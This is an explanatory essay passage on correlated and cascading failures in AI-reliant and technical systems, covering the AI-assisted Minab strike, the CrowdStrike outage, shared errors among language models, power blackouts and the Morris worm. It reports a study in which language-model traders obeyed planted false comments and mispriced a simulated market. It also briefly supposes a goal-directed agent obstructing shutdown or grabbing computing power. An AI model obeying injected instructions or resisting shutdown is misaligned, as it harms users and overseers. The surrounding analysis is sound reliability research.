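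*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, gives a total of more than 13,000 within 38 days. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, credited AI with cutting some work from hours or days to seconds.

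On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

The most detailed account comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. American databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system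 not connected to the main targeting database. Maven received the outdated record and recommended the site as a target for the first day.

The officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, and some users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the strikes also left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Spending an hour on each of the first day's targets would have taken that one person about 25 working weeks.

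A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Torpey also reports that Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one.

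Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the mistake was unlikely to be the result of new technology and was probably a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar case and points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The two accounts are compatible, since people let the record go out of date and trust in Maven may then have removed a chance to notice. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to hold back its findings until after the elections of 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it still had not released them.

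Speed explains less of this failure than it does of Knight's. Nobody could correct the mistake once the missiles were close to the school, but the building had been there for years and the record had been wrong for about nine years. Commanders could have checked fixed targets before the war began. The margin became negative because they tried to approve so many targets so quickly with so few people.

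Whether this was an accident is disputed. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by attacking while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. If the mission is right, the strike was reckless, which is worse than the negligence behind most accidents, even if nobody meant to kill children.

If it was an accident, the published accounts suggest a component failure more than a system accident. According to the law and policy website Just Security, the preliminary military inquiry's core finding was a targeting error caused by outdated coding of the site. A similar error occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had located their target wrongly, and databases that should have caught the mistake did not show where the embassy was. The case for a system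 accident rests on the combination of the unconnected databases, the staff cuts and the mistaken belief that Maven would catch bad records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The full findings could change the classification, particularly if they show what Maven's users had been told about it.

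A missile's blast area limits the deaths from one wrong record, but a fast targeting system can act on many wrong records before anyone learns of the first. If one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets had been a mistake as deadly as the one in Minab, about 2,000 people would have died. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without those checks, nobody can know how many of the records were wrong.

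## Correlated failure when many systems share a model

A fault in a program that thousands of organisations run can affect all of them at once. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out an update for Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. The update required Falcon to check 21 values, but the installed program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read a part of memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed.

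CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The harm was serious but not catastrophic, because the crash left the machines and most of their data intact, and nearly all the machines were working again within about ten days. The crash also affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, and machines with other security software kept running.

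This was a common-mode failure, which can happen in three ways. Systems may contain the same component, as these computers did. They may contain different components that are similar enough to make the same mistakes, such as language models that rival companies have trained on much the same text. Or they may receive the same faulty input. If a credit bureau changes how it records missed payments, the change can mislead every lender that buys the records, however different their models are. Using a second supplier helps a lot if the problem is a shared component, but it helps little if the second product makes the same mistakes, and not at all if both products read the same bad data. In all three cases, systems can fail together without one failure causing another.

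### Why adding more systems stops helping

Suppose N systems estimate the same quantity, such as the value of a bond, and someone averages their estimates. Each system's error is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two systems' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

To find the variance of the sum of the errors, count σ² once for each of the N systems and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. The total is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

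(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks as N grows, but ρσ² stays the same. With 100 systems and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307 times a single system's variance. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.01 times. This table gives the variance of the average as a share of one system's variance.

| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
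|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.802 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.800 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand systems are therefore only slightly better than three independent ones, which would leave a variance of 0.333.

Correlation can also make failures cluster without changing their average number. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose a vital program on one day in a hundred, so that on average one hospital is affected each day. If the failures are independent, ten or more hospitals will lose the program on the same day about once in 36,000 years, and on ordinary days neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If the program always fails everywhere at once, all 100 hospitals lose it together about once every hundred days. Each hospital's failure rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Spare capacity that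 easily covers one failure may not cover a hundred, so correlation is one way in which individually minor faults could add up to a catastrophe.

### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers have long hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The system runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million tests.

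The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. Which university the students attended did not matter much, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred at both. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

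The usual explanation, from the researchers Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are hard for every program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this, in which the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose two programs never fail on the same 90% of inputs and each fails a tenth of the time on the other 10%, so that each has an overall failure rate of 1%. If their failures on the hard inputs are otherwise independent, both will fail on one input in 1,000, which is ten times the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

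Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written code. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 language models, asking for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million-test run, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. The versions had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. Versions from different companies' tools and in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

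Voting still helped. A single version failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the ones that several programs shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the fraction was under 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model.

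Failures can also be negatively correlated. If two methods tend to fail on different inputs, they can fail together less often than independence predicts. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired programs from 14 language models with one another and with old human-written ones, counting a failure only if both programs failed. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, but the size of the improvement depended on the task and the programming language. All these experiments used small, self-contained programs, so they provide little evidence about faults in the connections between the parts of a large system.

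### How similar language models' mistakes are

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared components. Buying from different companies may not prevent correlated failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

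Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Ghanem points out that the engineering standard for independent software checks requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Two organisations that meet all three conditions can still license the same model.

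Random guessing is too low a baseline, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared pairs of models from a group of 38 on ten sets of questions, and corrected for this by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than this estimate predicted. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for the maximum, the excess was about 0.17 for models whose writing shared the most patterns and 0.09 for those whose writing shared the fewest. Tempting answers therefore probably explain much of the raw agreement, but not all of it.

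Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 models scoring real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. That figure would have been only 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Variety among models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than fully independent decisions would have. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case every firm was right to reject them.

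*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation, an average of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. By the formula above, averaging all three would leave 85% of a single model's variance. But the 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because a forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fairer comparison would use human errors on the same 568 questions. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to the human forecasters on the site, though the sample was too small to rule out a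 modest effect.

Shared training data probably causes much of this correlated failure. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every model in a group failed the same person and divided this by the rate expected if the models failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same 1%. If both actually wrongly reject the same 5%, the ratio is 5. Training the models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it. Using a foundation model's fixed output as the input to a small new model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole foundation model for each task.

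*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when developers with only one data set can avoid joint failures. Retraining with different random numbers can produce models that fail on different people if the mistakes come from chance during training, but it will not help if they come from a gap in the data. If one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual but sound finances, a sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on such a sample may reject all the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a sample of about 4,600.

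Companies also train new models on the outputs of an existing one, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) reports that models distilled from one parent share more weaknesses, so an attacker needs fewer different attacks to compromise most of them.

### Markets in which every trader reads the same news

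A group of models with correlated errors can be useful or dangerous, depending on the information its members receive. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each response that followed the gap between the price and the true value, then compared the remainders. These matched more closely when the two models being compared were more capable. Averaging over any number of models could not lower the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs.

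Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The larger the share of language-model traders, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another experiment, every language-model trader received eight comments each round claiming that its figure for the true value was 25–30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower one. Each increase in these traders' share then widened the average gap between price and true value, which reached five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market.

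The false comments are an example of systems failing together because they share an input. Since the comments told the traders what to do, a mixture of different models might well have obeyed them too, in which case using models from different suppliers would have given little protection. Unlike real markets, the simulation had no people who disbelieved the news or who profited by betting against those who believed it. Such people ended the Flash Crash.

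Ross and colleagues' trading "agents" were models that received prices and comments and returned an order in each round. The comments, the models' usual responses to such comments and the rule by which orders moved the price are enough to explain the mispricing, without supposing that the models wanted to push the price down or were aware of one another. The variance formula contains only a number of systems, a variance and a correlation, so it applies equally to a hundred thermometers from one badly calibrated batch. Goals would matter if the traders had agreed among themselves to move the price, but the mispricing did not require such an agreement.

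### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total welfare

Each of these failures requires a fault or a piece of false information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do harm without either, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, and each firm can use its own manager's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The managers make mistakes independently of each other. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

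In an example that fits their theorem, three candidates would earn a firm $200,000, $100,000 and nothing. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for a manager and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The managers then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. Each firm can expect to earn the following amounts.

| Your firm uses | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
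|---|---|---|
| Its manager | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| The algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns $123,600, less than the $124,100 it would have earned if neither had bought it. The loss comes from the second firm's choice. Its own manager would judge the remaining candidates independently and may find a good one the first firm overlooked, but if it uses the shared ranking, it hires the second-ranked candidate even if the ranking overlooked a better one.

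The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common or that the losses are large. In this example the loss is under half a percent, and it appears only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the two firms would not both buy the algorithm, and above that range, both would be better off with it.

### The case for sharing

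Raghavan, who helped to prove the theorem, argues with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less of a problem than most writers on it suppose. The most common objection is that every firm will reject a person whom the shared algorithm rejects. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms rank people. With three candidates and two jobs, one person goes without a job under any system. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Firms that share a ranking do not all reject the same people either, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next.

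This answer works well where the number of places is fixed. It is weaker where an organisation accepts everyone above a cut-off, and Hedden and Raghavan agree that a single algorithm would then make people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Lending is often closer to this case than hiring is, since a bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower does not have to lend the money to somebody else. The answer doesn't apply to outages such as the one in which Falcon crashed 8.5 million computers, because nobody gained what the computers' owners lost.

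Kim and colleagues' simulation supports part of the critics' case. When each firm could hire only one person and all the firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because a candidate whom one firm wanted had offers from many. The firms did worst under this arrangement and best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety.

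Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a set of different algorithms contains more information than any one of them. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared algorithm, but doubt that this is practical. As the variance formula shows, combining algorithms helps only to the extent that they differ. If one company ran the combined algorithm as a single service, an outage would also cut off everyone who relied on it at the same time.

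Users who share one well-tested component can split the cost of testing it, a single repair corrects every copy, and an auditor looking for bias has one system to examine instead of hundreds. Suppose that 100 hospitals could each build a program that fails on 2% of days, or share one that fails on 0.2% of days, but everywhere at once. Sharing cuts the average number of failures from two a day to one every five days. It is the worse choice only if a hundred simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of a hundred separate ones. They almost certainly would not if the program sorts letters, but they might if it controls the supply of drugs or electricity, because the usual remedy for a local failure is help from somewhere that is still working.

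### What financial authorities have said

Competing banks and investors already react to the same news, so financial stability authorities have taken an interest in shared models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. It added that trading programs might take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.

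In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, looked at how well authorities could detect such a build-up. It found that most were at an early stage of monitoring AI, and that they lacked comparable data on which firms depend on which suppliers. In a report that December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's body for risks to the whole financial system, listed model uniformity among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk.

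None of these warnings described a financial crisis that a shared AI model had already caused. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests designed around AI. To measure correlation, such a test would have to run the same scenario on many firms' models at once, because a firm can't tell from its own model whether its rivals' models would fail on the same day.

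## Failures that die out and failures that spread

In July 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. None of these crashes caused another, so the number of failures depended only on how many machines received the update. In other accidents, one failure causes the next, and the total depends on the average number of further failures each one causes, called the propagation ratio, R. A failure is self-limiting if R is below 1, because each round of failures is then smaller, on average, than the one before. It is self-propagating if R is above 1, because the rounds can then grow.

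### How large a cascade gets

Suppose one part fails and R is 0.8. On average the first failure causes 0.8 more, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. The expected total is S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + ... Multiplying the series by R removes its first term, so RS = S − 1, which gives

S = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 5 failures if R is 0.8, 20 if R is 0.95 and 100 if R is 0.99. Small changes in R therefore matter most when R is close to 1. These figures are averages, and most cascades are smaller. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of first failures cause no others, and a few large cascades raise the average to 5.

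If each failure causes an average of R = 1.1 new ones, the expected number of new failures in the thirtieth round is 1.1³⁰, or about 17, and the total by then is about 180. Growth slows and eventually stops because more and more failures strike parts that are already down. In a system of 100,000 parts where failures strike at random, each failure causes fewer than one new one on average once about 9,000 parts have failed, and the cascade ends at roughly 18,000. However, about 82% of cascades that start from one failure with R at 1.1 die out early.

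The formula also covers accidents that begin with many failures at once. If a shared cause breaks 1,000 machines and R is 0.8, the expected total is 5,000 failures. Even if R is zero, the total is 1,000. A low R therefore does not protect against common-mode failure, which can happen without propagation.

### What raises and lowers the ratio

In a power grid, failures spread mainly because load shifts to neighbouring parts. Suppose five lines can each carry 100 units. If each carries 70 and one fails, the other four carry 87.5 each and hold. If each carries 85 and one fails, the other four would have to carry about 106 each, so they all fail too. The only difference between the two cases is how much spare capacity the lines had.

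The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a failure that spread in 1965. A protective device disconnected one of five lines carrying power from an Ontario plant towards Toronto. The other four disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting cascade cut off power to 30 million people.

Forced selling, as in the crypto liquidations of October 2025, works similarly. The formula for the selling program of 2010, 900/(1 − 0.09*m*), is the cascade formula with R = 0.09*m* and 900 initial sales. Copying is a third mechanism, and it can be very fast because copying a program takes almost no resources.

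Failures also spread further when they disable the tools people need to repair them. If a failed system causes 0.2 new failures an hour and takes four hours to repair, R is 0.8. If the repair takes six hours because the phones are down too, R rises to 1.2.

Several things lower R besides running out of parts that can fail. Systems may differ too much for the same fault to affect them all. If a fault can copy itself to only half of the machines it reaches, R is half what it would otherwise be. Prices can give people a reason to correct a failure, as they did for the buyers who ended the Flash Crash. Isolating a system cuts the connections through which failures spread, but it also keeps help from reaching that system.

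### The North American blackout of August 2003

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, lost the software that warned its operators of trouble on the grid. The program had stalled while processing an alarm. The fault was in a system of four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Nothing alerted the operators that the program had stalled, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

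At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup. The program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the first server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None of the lines was overloaded, and the first was carrying 44% of its rated load. As each line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities and other callers reported trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

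Just before 4:06 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected although nothing had touched it. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, had measured high current and low voltage. A distant short circuit produces the same readings, but this time heavy load caused them. Over the next five minutes, relays of the same kind or with similar settings disconnected 13 more important lines. The relays all worked as set, and the Task Force called them "the common mode of failure" that accelerated the cascade's spread.

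Without these relays, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before heat made them sag into something. That might have given operators time to save the rest of the grid by cutting off some customers. Events in 1996 support this. On 2 July, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the cascade that followed cut off 2 million people across the western United States and beyond. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator contained the disturbance by cutting off some customers by hand.

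The last stage of the 2003 blackout took about three minutes, and by 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down. It affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of whom waited four days for power. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The cascade stopped partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance, and partly because denser networks to the south and west could absorb them. The disconnections also split the grid, leaving most of New England as an island that had enough generation to match its demand and kept its power. Québec was barely affected because almost all its connections to its neighbours were direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily.

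NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability, attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, all of which they could have corrected beforehand. It rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Its explanation is convincing for the first part of the accident, since untrimmed trees are an ordinary maintenance failure. The spread looks more like a system accident, because relays that were working correctly together produced a result none of their owners intended. But backup relays had also disconnected heavily loaded lines in 1965 and 1996, so even that danger was not entirely new.

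### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Automatic disconnection also spread the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of Europe's grid operators, describes a combination of factors with no single root cause. Many generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of AC power that does no useful work but affects voltage. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further, and more generators reached their limits.

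Plants near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, plants near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and plants in several other provinces within the next two seconds. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last connection to France. More than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in some parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The panel found that some generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. But T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish what caused most of the disconnections in one early group, so the start of the cascade is less certain than the rest.

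The emergency plans worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They cut off customers when generation runs short, whereas this cascade came from high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Operators could lower it with equipment called shunt reactors, but they had to connect these by hand. About 42% of the reactor capacity was still unconnected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect it. In simulations, larger reserves for controlling voltage could have prevented the cascade.

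The rest of Europe was unaffected, apart from a brief disturbance in southern France. Officials reported eight deaths in Spain and Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. It also found none in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

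### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got into other machines by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. The internet then connected just over 60,000 computers.

Morris did not want the worm to overload the machines it reached, so before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. If the computer answered yes, the worm normally moved on. But Morris worried that administrators would program their machines to answer yes falsely. According to court documents described in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, he therefore made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

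Without this exception, R would have fallen to zero once every vulnerable machine had a copy. Because of it, a copy that tried 70 machines would start ten new copies even if all 70 already had the worm. Morris had underestimated how often the copies would check the same machines. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports that the worm spread to thousands of computers, and that some became so overloaded with copies that they stopped working.

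The worm could infect only two families of computer, which limited the damage. Many administrators disconnected their machines from the network to keep the worm out, but this also cut them off from the first steps to stop it, which researchers at Berkeley had worked out by 5 a.m. the next day and published over the network. The worm stopped spreading once administrators fixed the flaws, and it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours, according to the IETF's *Helminthiasis of the Internet*.

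The worm is only partly an example of an accident without an agent, because Morris wrote it to enter other people's computers without permission. Some people at the time thought it had escaped during a test, but even if it had, the break-ins were part of its design. The overload was an accident, though, and the copying rule fully explains it without assuming the program had a goal.

### What blackout statistics show

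Large blackouts are rare, but the Task Force notes that they happen more often than a normal distribution would predict. Engineers call the distribution of blackout sizes heavy-tailed. The cascade model offers one explanation. When R is exactly 1, the number of cascades above a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, so cascades of at least 10,000 failures are about a third as common as cascades of at least 1,000. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000, cascades of at least 1,000 would be about 8,000 times as common as cascades of at least 10,000.

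Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and their colleagues have studied this pattern since the early 2000s. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), they conjecture that power grids move towards R = 1 on their own. In their account, growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts become common, and companies then add capacity until the pressure to spend fades. The Task Force observed that utilities had spent 10 to 15 years meeting higher demand with few major new lines, which fits the first half of this account.

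Measurements seem to show the opposite. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculated an average R of only 0.28 from records of line failures. Cascading still had a large effect on the rare big events, since only 0.2% of events began with more than five lines out of service but 2.7% ended that way. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) treats R as always below 1 in blackouts, so that every cascade eventually dies out.

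The two views are easier to reconcile if R changes with conditions. R can rise well above 1 for a few minutes on a bad day, as it seems to have done in August 2003, and still have a low average over many days. A grid's average R is therefore a poor predictor of how far failures will spread on its worst day.

Heavy tails don't prove that much larger blackouts are coming. The Task Force's chart covers only 1984 to 1997, and any such record contains few of the largest events, so nobody can tell from it how far the pattern continues. Storms caused some of the outages on the chart, and a storm can bring down many lines without a cascade. A blackout also cannot spread beyond the connected grid.

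The number of people who lose power is a poor measure of harm. The Iberian blackout affected about as many people as the 2003 blackout but ended much sooner. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, researchers would need to know how often large blackouts last for weeks, and they can't learn that from a distribution of blackout sizes.

### Whether a failure needs a motive to keep going

Failures in AI without goals can continue well after someone notices them, even though the AI does not try to prevent a shutdown. An agent whose aims depended on a failing system might acquire more computing power or obstruct the people trying to shut the system down, but a scoring model does neither.

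A failure without a goal behind it does not adapt to countermeasures. The Morris worm stopped when administrators fixed the flaws it used, whereas a capable agent might have looked for new ones. This makes such failures easier to end once people understand them. Until then, R can still exceed 1, because several ordinary mechanisms can spread a failure without a motive.

Copying is the clearest example. The worm used more and more computing power without any desire for it. Switching off a machine was not enough to get rid of it, because copies on other computers could infect the machine again within minutes of a restart.

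Automatic retries can also keep a failure going after its original cause has gone. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 900, and that each user's program tries up to four times if it gets no answer. After a brief fault, a backlog of repeated requests overloads the server. It wastes so much work on requests whose senders have given up that it answers only 500 a second in time. With retries included, requests then keep arriving at about 2,700 a second, so the server stays overloaded even though the fault is gone and users are making no more new requests than before. Engineers call this a metastable failure. It ends only if someone blocks some of the requests or adds capacity. A language model that thousands of programs call automatically could fail in the same way.

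People may also have their own reasons to keep a faulty system running. At 3:42 p.m. on the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff learned that the alarms were not working and discussed a full restart of the control software with the operators. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even less of the system available during a restart. That evening, the company learned from the manufacturer that a full restart was the only remedy.

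## Errors in chained language-model pipelines and retrieval loops

FirstEnergy's operators relied on frozen alarms for well over an hour because nothing on their screens looked wrong. A language model's mistakes are similarly hard to notice because a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. If a program passes the answer to another model, the mistake goes with it.

Suppose an insurer's program calls a language model four times for each letter, in a fixed order, to extract the facts, summarise them, classify the letter and draft a reply. A customer whose policy began on 1 April writes that she had an accident on 03/05, meaning 3 May, but the first call records 5 March. The later calls make no new mistakes, but they rely on that date, so the summary puts the accident before the start of the policy, the third call classifies the claim as invalid, and the fourth drafts a refusal.

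### How errors compound

If each step is correct with probability *p* and errors at different steps are independent, all *n* steps are correct with probability *pⁿ*. At an error rate of 2% per step, 82% of runs are free of errors after 10 steps, but only 36% after 50. If a checker catches 80% of the errors and someone corrects every error it catches, the rate falls to 0.4% per step, and 82% of runs are free of errors after 50 steps.

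| Steps | Error-free runs without a checker | Error-free runs with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this formula, often cited as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, also implies that gains that look tiny on a short test can make much longer chains practical. If each step is correct with probability *p*, half of all runs contain an error after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

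### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: errors are independent, any error spoils the run, and no later step repairs an error.

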